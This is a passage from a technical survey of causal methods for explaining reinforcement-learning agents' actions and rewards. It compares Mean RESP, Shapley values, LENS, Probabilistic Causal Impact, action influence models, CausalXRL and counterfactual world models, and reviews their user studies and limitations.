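This second model suits planners, which store rewards and transition probabilities explicitly. A trained neural network doesn't contain them in a form that an analyst can edit and interpret, so Nashed and colleagues use only state features to explain such policies. To find out whether a reward shaped a network's behaviour, an analyst would have to retrain the network with a different reward. Neither model can explain why a random event followed the action.

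### Mean RESP

To find and score causes, Nashed and colleagues use an algorithm called Mean RESP. For an action and a set of features X, it works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a witness set from the other features, starting with the empty set, and give its members new values.
2. Check that changing any or all of the witnesses leaves the action as it was. This is condition 2(b).
3. Change X as well, and find the fraction of its possible values that alter the action. This tests condition 2(a).
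4. Average the results over all settings of witness sets of that size, and divide by 1 + |W|.

One version stops at the smallest size of witness set that gives a positive score, while another continues through all sizes.

When the cautious car faces a red light and a pedestrian, changing the light makes no difference if there are no witnesses. With the pedestrian as the witness, there are two settings, and the light matters only when the pedestrian is absent. In that setting, one of the light's two possible values changes the action, which contributes 1/2. The average over both settings is 1/4, and dividing by 1 + 1 gives a score of 1/8. This is lower than the plain responsibility of 1/2 because Mean RESP also depends on how many settings and values make a difference.

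### Comparison with Shapley values

Many tools for explaining machine-learning models use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a policy's action, the method fixes the features at their actual values one at a time while the rest vary at random. It records how much fixing each feature raises the probability of the action, then averages this over every possible order.

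If red lights and pedestrians are each present half the time, the cautious car brakes with probability 3/4 before we fix anything. Fixing the red light first raises this to 1, a gain of 1/4. Fixing it after the pedestrian adds nothing, because the car is already certain to brake. The average gain is 1/8. These are the results for the red light under both policies, using the version of Mean RESP that stops early:

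| | Cautious car | Reckless car |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary by itself | No | Yes |
| Sufficient by itself | Yes | No |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Mean RESP | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The two scores agree for one car and differ for the other. Nashed and colleagues show that Mean RESP, when averaged over all sizes of witness set, is a version of the Shapley value that gives less weight to larger witness sets. Mean RESP also ignores settings in which the witnesses alone would change the action. It can score several features as a set, whereas common Shapley tools score each feature separately.

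They compared the methods on 60 states from each of four simulated tasks, which were landing a spacecraft, driving a taxi, playing blackjack and driving on a highway. Mean RESP based on the 2001 definition sometimes correlated more strongly with the Shapley values than with Mean RESP based on the 2005 definition. On average, the lists of most important features differed by about 10 to 20 per cent, so a user shown only the top few features may get a different explanation depending on the method. The comparison doesn't show which list is right, because there was no correct list to check them against.

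### The cost of an exact answer

An exact search has to go through combinations of features, witnesses and values, and their number grows exponentially. Dividing each of the spacecraft task's eight features into 20 values already gives 25.6 billion states. The model of rewards and transitions can be larger than the set of states. For example, a room with 16 tiles and four moves has up to 1,024 transition probabilities and as many rewards.

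For the model of rewards and transitions, Nashed and colleagues' proof that their method is exact also covers only planning problems with a fixed number of steps. For other problems, they ignore distant states and remove some links between the rest. They can also limit the size of the witness set, or change a general rule, such as how often the floor makes an agent slip, instead of changing each transition probability separately.

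The other remedy is to sample the combinations at random. In the timing tests, the exact version became very slow as the number of features rose, while the sampled version stayed fast and came close to the exact scores. Every cause found by sampling meets the definition, but sampling can miss some causes. If a cause has a score of 0.125, the chance of missing it after 50 samples is at most about 0.1 per cent. If the score is 0.01, the chance is at most about 60 per cent. The method is therefore much better at finding strong causes than at showing that a feature had no influence.

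### How people judged the explanations

Nashed and colleagues also ran two user studies with participants from the United States and Canada. In the first, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four explanations came from the causal framework and used state features, rewards, transition probabilities or likely future states. The other three came from earlier methods that used rules of thumb to pick state features, rewards or transition probabilities.

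Participants preferred the causal explanation to the competing one for each of these three kinds of information. They also preferred explanations based on state features to those based on rewards or transition probabilities. In one case, the older method's only explanation for a car's move to the right lane was that the car had been in the left lane. The causal explanation also included the facts that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty.

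This is good evidence that people like these explanations, but it doesn't show that they understand the car better, because participants didn't have to predict what it would do next. Some may also have preferred the causal explanations because they gave more detail. The ACTER study found that explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their understanding.

The second study had 199 participants. Some imagined being passengers with no control over the car, and the rest imagined being drivers who could ask to take over. Each person watched eight clips, each with one explanation from the causal framework. They rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation increased their trust, improved their understanding and was necessary.

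Drivers and passengers gave different ratings to explanations based on future states (p = 0.005). The difference for rewards was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and Nashed and colleagues found no difference for the other two kinds. Ratings of trust and understanding were closely correlated (0.68), and the most common answer to all the questions was "somewhat agree". There was no group without explanations, so we can't tell from this study how much the explanations changed people's trust. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported trust is a weak measure and that the simulation wasn't very realistic.

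### Necessity and sufficiency for single predictions

Watson and colleagues start from a broader definition that applies to any predictive model f. Let c be a condition on the input z, such as "the door is closed", and let y be the output. They define

- sufficiency as P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1)
- necessity as P(c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y)

The analyst chooses the distribution of inputs, called the context. Sufficiency is then the fraction of inputs meeting the condition that also produce the output, and necessity is the fraction of inputs producing the output that also meet the condition. A condition is highly necessary if few inputs produce the output without meeting it.

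These quantities differ from Tian and Pearl's PN and PS. Watson and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 loan applicants, half of whom have a degree. The bank approves 5 applicants with a degree and 10 without one. Watson and colleagues conclude that a degree is largely unnecessary, because only a third of successful applicants have one. In contrast, the bank rejects 80 per cent of applicants without a degree, which they treat as a measure of how sufficient lacking a degree is for rejection.

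But that 80 per cent isn't PN either. If applicants had received their degrees at random, PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1 under Tian and Pearl's bounds, and would be 0.8 under Galhotra and Halpern's independence assumption. So the example is a stronger argument against using that percentage to measure necessity than against PN itself.

The key room shows a drawback of Watson and colleagues' definition. It gives a closed door a necessity of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.998 for agent B taking the key, although B takes it whether the door is open or closed. We have to compare these figures with how often doors are closed and how often B takes the key overall. The framework can also reproduce PN and PS, but only if the analyst builds the context from counterfactual cases.

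LENS, an algorithm by Watson and colleagues, estimates the sufficiency of each candidate condition and keeps those that exceed a chosen threshold. It then discards any condition if the user would prefer another that also passes, such as a simpler one. It also reports the fraction of cases with the explained output that the remaining conditions cover. Watson and colleagues show that a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the sufficiency of sets of features, whereas LENS identifies particular sets that are sufficient.

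In a test on 100 credit applications, the explanations from LENS always met the threshold of 0.9, while those from a rival method, Anchors, missed it in 14 per cent of cases. LENS is this reliable because it checks every candidate, which becomes impractical for inputs such as images unless someone first reduces them to a few meaningful features.

Watson and colleagues tested LENS on classifiers for credit, income, spam and film reviews, but not on agents. A policy that chooses among a few actions is formally a classifier of states, so LENS could be applied to one. The analyst would have to decide which states belong in the context, and would again face the problem of unreachable states.

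### Estimating instead of searching

Urbaniak and colleagues' method, Probabilistic Causal Impact (September 2026), is meant to keep the theory of actual causes without its exhaustive search. Their main example is a bank that checks the credit score of male applicants and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her without looking at it. Neither her sex nor her credit mattered according to the simple test, which changes one fact at a time.

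Alice never failed a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause of the rejection. Her credit score is not an actual cause. The fact we hold fixed is the witness, and it keeps its actual value, as in Halpern's 2015 definition.

Halpern's definition requires only that some witness set reveals such a dependence, but finding one may require checking an enormous number of sets. Probabilistic Causal Impact draws candidate causes, witness sets and alternative values at random from distributions that the analyst chooses. For each draw, it holds the witnesses at their actual values and tests whether the outcome would remain if the candidates also kept their actual values, and whether it would change if they took the alternative values. It then averages the results over many draws to give a score.

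Averaging can also give unlikely circumstances less weight. Urbaniak and colleagues compare someone who drops a lit match beside a fuel pump with someone who drops one far away, where it sets fire to a passing squirrel that then runs to the petrol station. A definition that needs only one suitable witness set counts both people equally as causes of the fire, while a weighted average can assign less responsibility to the second.

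The score depends on the chosen distributions, however, and important combinations may rarely be drawn. With two interchangeable keys, the outcome changes only if a draw removes both. If each draw removes each key independently with probability one half, a quarter of draws remove both. With 20 interchangeable keys, about one draw in a million removes them all. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, finding a rare dependence by sampling can take as much computation as an exhaustive search. They prove that under certain conditions the exact score is positive only for actual causes, but this doesn't guarantee that a limited sample will find them.

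In their experiments, the method agreed with the theory of actual causes on all ten checks in a small artificial model, which included overdetermination and backup causes. It also worked on problems too large for an exact search to finish within an hour. Other tests used a model of a system that changes over time and a deployed valuation model trained on millions of data points. None of the tests involved a reinforcement-learning agent.

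The method could explain an agent's action by running on the policy itself, but to explain a reward it would need a complete probabilistic causal model of the environment, including the mechanisms behind chance events. Urbaniak and colleagues note that even a flexible neural model doesn't determine which mechanism is correct.

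## What a causal model of the environment must contain

To explain why an agent got a reward, an analyst needs a causal model of the environment as well as the agent. What the model must contain depends on the question. We can use the idealised key room, where the door starts closed half the time and the lock always works, to see which questions we can't answer correctly when the model leaves something out.

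### Variables and arrows

The model needs variables that people understand and can set separately. Suppose a program reduces the room to one number, which is 1 if the agent can get through the doorway and 0 if it can't. This number predicts the reward perfectly, but it is 1 whether the door is open or the agent has the key. We can't use it to work out whether the agent would have got the reward without the key, because setting it to 0 takes away the key and closes the door.

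The model must also specify the direction of each influence. Agent A takes the key exactly when the door is closed, so its records fit a model in which the door affects whether A takes the key, but they fit equally well a model in which taking the key affects the door. If we keep A from taking the key, the second model wrongly predicts that the door will be open and the reward certain, when the correct probability of reward is one half.

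Here the order of events determines the direction, because the door is open or closed before the agent moves. Many learned models use the same idea and allow arrows only from one time step to the next. This doesn't help when two things happen within the same step, as with the leader and the imitator in the corridor.

### The policy as a separate equation

We can use a model of the room without the agent to predict whether the reward will follow if we make the agent take the key. We also need to model the agent to predict whether it will take the key if we close the door, and whether it will then get the reward, since an agent that never picks up keys would be stuck.

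The policy also needs its own equation. Suppose an analyst uses agent A's episodes to fit one equation that predicts the reward directly from the door. The equation says that the reward always follows, which is true for A. If we replace A with an agent that ignores keys, the equation still predicts a reward every time, although the new agent gets it only half the time. With separate equations for the agent and the room, we would replace only the agent's. (A causal model of how a planner chose its policy can't take the place of this equation, because it doesn't show what the policy does to the room.)

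### Hidden common causes

If the log leaves out the door, the key looks useless to agent A, and the model wrongly predicts the effect of forcing A to leave the key. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Doctors may give aggressive treatment to patients they sense are very ill, and the treatment then looks harmful in the records even if it helps.

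A hidden variable is harmless in this respect if it doesn't affect the action. Suppose half the locks are rusty, and the key turns in every clean lock but in only 80 per cent of rusty ones. If the agent can't see the rust, a log that omits rust still gives the correct overall success rate of 90 per cent. If the agent sees the rust and uses the key only on clean locks, the log shows the key working every time. A model fitted to that log would overestimate how often the key works when we force the agent to use it.

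*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves a result similar to Schulte and Poupart's for robots that handle objects whose physical properties are partly hidden. If the record leaves out a variable the policy used, the paper suggests choosing some actions at random, recording what the agent saw, or using other variables that indicate the missing one.

### Rare states and noise

Agent B leaves the key behind in only about three episodes out of 1,000. A model trained on B's episodes could predict almost every step correctly and still have learned very little about what happens when an agent reaches a closed door without the key. But we need to know this to work out whether B would have got the reward without the key.

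To answer counterfactual questions, the model must also include the noise. In the stiff lock example, we can't tell from a table of success rates whether oil would have helped on the attempt that failed, because the table doesn't show how the bad luck in that attempt would have affected an oiled lock.

### A hand-drawn graph with learned equations

People can draw the graph of a causal model and have a program learn the equations. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) did this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* for an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent had four actions and nine state variables, such as the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and destroyed enemy units.

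In their action influence model, each arrow is labelled with an action. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains new units. As the agent learns to play, a regression program uses the agent's stored experience to fit an equation for each variable and each action that affects it.

To answer "Why did the agent build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that bring a reward. If the chain is long, it keeps only the first effect and the last links before the reward. To answer "Why not barracks?", it works out a second chain for building barracks and the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, then reports the differences. In one example, the agent has one supply depot but would have three in the alternative situation. The program therefore answers that the agent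 built a depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

These answers explain what an action is good for, which may not be why the agent chose it. With a graph like this for the key room, the explanation would be that the agent takes the key to open the door and get the reward. The explanation would be the same for agent A, which responds to the door, and agent B, which always takes the key, because the graph has no equation for the policy.

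Madumal and colleagues predict the agent's next action with a rule of thumb that picks the action whose equation predicts the largest change. The rule was right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57 per cent in a walking task, where actions are continuous quantities. The model has no noise, so its "why not" answers compare two situations rather than replay what happened.

### The StarCraft II study

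Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent, and those in three of the groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

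| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| List of relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People who saw the simpler causal graph scored higher than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.006) or a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The gain over no explanation was 2.4 points, or slightly more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. The more detailed graph was not significantly better than either alternative. People without explanations scored barely above 8, the score someone would get by always answering "I don't know".

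Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. They found the simpler causal explanations more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the lists of variables, but there was no significant difference in how well they felt they understood the agent or in how much they trusted it. The researchers measured trust by asking how confident participants were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they thought it was.

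This is good evidence that the explanations helped people predict the agent, but weaker evidence that the graph's arrows are correct, because a graph with a wrong arrow could still help people guess which action usually comes next.

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), collected 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about such agents. Most of the explanations mentioned a later action that the current one made possible, as in "it took the key so that it could open the door". The new method therefore predicts that later action. It also represents the policy as a decision tree, which supplies the equation missing from the earlier model. In a study with 90 people, its explanations worked better than two alternatives.

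### Learning the graph from data

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023), a program also learns the graph, although people still choose the variables. The program draws an arrow from a variable at one step to a variable at the next if the two are still related when it holds all the other current variables and actions fixed. A neural network then learns how much each arrow matters under each action. To explain an action, the program runs the policy and the learned model forward for several steps and highlights the paths that lead to rewards.

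In an artificial environment with misleading correlations, this method identified 99.3 per cent of the causal dependencies correctly. A version that used the network's weights without first learning a graph scored 90.0 per cent. In a StarCraft II task, that version produced false explanations, for example that the number of supply depots grows by itself over time.

But in the same task, the full method found no arrow from workers to money, even though more workers bring in more money in the game. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent hadn't built enough workers during training to reveal the effect. Someone who asked this model whether more workers would have earned the agent more money would get the wrong answer.

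In a spacecraft-landing game, the program found no causes for whether the craft was at rest. Yu and colleagues conclude that the data was too limited to reveal the causes and that resting was not important to the agent's policy. The first conclusion undermines the second, because too little data could hide the causes of something the agent was trying hard to achieve.

The method also assumes that chance affects each variable separately. If a gust of wind slammed the door and blew the key away, the model would treat these as unrelated accidents. Kekić and colleagues avoid learning such a graph by shifting the agent's actions at random and summarizing the episode in one number, but this loses the separate variables.

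### CausalXRL

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, use a faster method to learn the graph. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game where a blue and a red player collect resources and build units to fight each other. The method works as follows:

1. Experts choose the variables, such as the number of barracks or heavy units on each side.
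2. The researchers replay episodes and record the variables each time one of them changes.
3. For each ordered pair of variables, a statistical model made of many small decision trees learns to predict the change in the second variable from the first and all the others.
4. The program uses this model to estimate how raising the first variable would affect the second. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of its estimates have the same sign.

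The arrows in the global graph hold across all episodes. A local graph uses the same trees to show the effects and their strengths in one state. One local graph showed that more blue ranged units would mean fewer red heavy units. The agent then built a ranged unit, which destroyed a red heavy unit.

The arrows reflect the game's rules and both players' habits. More barracks may lead to more ranged units partly because barracks can produce them and partly because this agent tends to build them. We therefore can't use the graph to predict what would happen with a different agent. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as models of the policy's behaviour, not of its internal reasoning.

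They also assume that the chosen variables include every relevant common cause. This seems doubtful in MicroRTS, because the unit counts leave out the units' positions and how badly they are damaged.

The arrows also depend on how strict the program's criterion is. When Zhang and colleagues changed it from a 90 to a 95 per cent interval, five arrows disappeared, including those from the blue base to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units. Under the rules, bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units, so a missing arrow doesn't mean that there is no effect.

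In tests on four games, the local graphs predicted agents' actions with 86.0 to 91.4 per cent accuracy. They were more accurate than an ordinary decision tree in three games, with the largest gain in a simplified MicroRTS (86.0 against 80.3 per cent), and slightly less accurate in the fourth. The tests covered only cases where the graph contained a cause for the action, so they don't show how well the method works when it finds none. Learning a graph took at most half a second, compared with up to 23 seconds for older methods.

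Eight experienced players of strategy games also tried CausalXRL. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the local graphs, but only four of eight with a tool that showed Shapley values and let them look at earlier states. For one question, they had to predict which blue units an increase in red heavy units would affect first, and they could read the answer from the graph. Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory because so few people took part.

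On a five-point scale, the players rated the local graphs 4.63 on average for helping them understand the agent and 4.75 for reliability, but they rated no other method for comparison. Two arrows showing that heavy and ranged units reduced each other's numbers confused one player until the experimenter explained that the agent was choosing between the two unit types.

### Why good prediction is not enough

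Some researchers treat accurate prediction as evidence that a model can also answer counterfactual questions. In *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026) use a learned model of a mobile-network simulator to produce counterfactual explanations. They report that the model closely approximates how the network changes from one step to the next.

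da Costa Cunha and colleagues make the claim more directly. They trained a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The correlation between the predicted and actual states averaged 0.997. They conclude that the model can reliably answer what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

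This is reasonable for the pole, because chance plays no part once the episode starts. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so we can use a sufficiently accurate model to answer counterfactual questions about any action it has learned about. But if the environment is random, we can use a function without a noise term to answer only interventional questions. The stiff lock, for example, opens 90 per cent of the time dry and 95 per cent of the time with oil. Without the noise term, we would calculate a 0.95 chance that oil would have helped even after a failed dry attempt, instead of the 0.5 we got earlier by keeping the noise.

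A high correlation can also hide mistakes about the events that matter most. In the key room, the door opens at most once per episode, so over 20 steps a model that always predicts no change to the door would be right at least 95 per cent of the time without having learned what the key does.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues also used their model to score how much each feature matters, by measuring how much a small change in it alters the predicted next state. The scores varied 82 per cent less between similar states than randomly assigned scores did. This is a weak test, since a program that gave every feature the same score in every state would not vary at all. The scores also describe the environment rather than the agent. A high score for the pole's angle shows that the angle affects how the cart and pole move, but we would need the policy to know whether it affects what the agent does.

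### Adding noise to a learned model

Some world models, learned models that predict the results of an agent's actions, include noise. They can infer the noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it with another action. But *Counterfactual World Models* proves that even a perfect fit to recorded transitions doesn't show that the same noise value represents the same chance conditions under both actions. The two mechanisms for the slippery floor illustrate the problem, because they fitted the same records but gave contradictory answers.

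The paper's method of reusing prediction errors, mentioned earlier, assumes that chance has nearly the same effect whichever action the agent takes. It estimates the counterfactual outcome as

- the observed outcome + the prediction for the other action − the prediction for the actual action

In four simulated physical tasks, this let the same world models explain 86–96 per cent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46 per cent. The method also found an action that would have reached the goal in 35–69 per cent of events. A planner that knew the true simulator, but not what had happened in the event, did so in only 14–23 per cent, so knowing how one attempt turned out can be more useful than knowing perfectly how an environment behaves on average.

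The assumption suits a boat in a slowly varying current, which pushes the boat by about the same amount whichever way it heads. It doesn't suit the stiff lock. If the lock stuck, the formula gives 0 + 0.95 − 0.90, or a 5 per cent chance that oil would have opened it. If the lock opened, the formula gives an impossible 105 per cent. The paper warns that the method can fail when outcomes change abruptly or when chance alters the strength of an action.

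*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual world models to train agents. It shows that a model that infers and reuses noise can, under certain conditions, give exact counterfactuals for one SCM that fits the MDP. Any such SCM is enough to separate the effects of actions from luck without biasing the agent's training. But an explanation of a particular episode needs the SCM that actually produced it, because others that fit the MDP may give different counterfactuals.

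### Checking a model with held-out interventions

da Costa Cunha and colleagues recommend checking causal models against held-out interventions, which are experiments whose results the analyst didn't use to build the model. The analyst records the model's prediction, carries out the intervention and compares the two. Testing on more steps from ordinary episodes is not enough, because the same correlations would usually hold there.

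For example, we could fit a model to agent A's ordinary episodes and use it to predict what happens when someone keeps A from the key. The model in which the key affects the door predicts that A will almost always get the reward. Déletang and colleagues measured a reward probability of 0.497, which rules that model out. As we saw, their results also rule out a model in which the door affects the reward only through the key.

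Similar tests can check the other requirements:

- To look for hidden common causes, force actions at random and compare the results with those of the agent's own choices in the same recorded state. For the rusty locks, the key would work 90 per cent of the time instead of 100.
- To check whether the policy has its own equation, put in a different agent, replace only that equation and see whether the predictions still hold.
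- To check rare states, start episodes there, for example at a closed door without the key.

Detecting small differences requires a lot of data. For example, telling a 90 per cent success rate from a 95 per cent one takes several hundred attempts at each. A model that passes some tests can still be wrong about interventions nobody has tried.

A counterfactual model should also return the observed outcome when we replay an episode unchanged. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) builds this requirement into training. A model without noise fails this check on the stiff lock, because it predicts a 90 per cent chance of opening even for an attempt that failed. Passing the check is only weak evidence that a model's counterfactuals are correct, because a program could return the recorded outcome for the original action and an ordinary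 prediction for every other action.

If a simulator lets us fix the noise, we can run the same episode with each action and check the counterfactual directly. Without such a simulator, we can sometimes show by experiment that chance does not have the same effect under every action. Suppose a hard push moves a crate between one and three tiles, while a gentle push always moves it one tile. The extra distance from pushing hard must then vary between attempts. But if both pushes vary by the same amount, we can't conclude that the extra distance is constant, because on an attempt where one push would move the crate unusually far, the other might move it unusually little.

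For the same reason, no experiment on real locks can narrow the earlier range of 0.5 to 1 for the probability that oil would have opened the lock that stuck.
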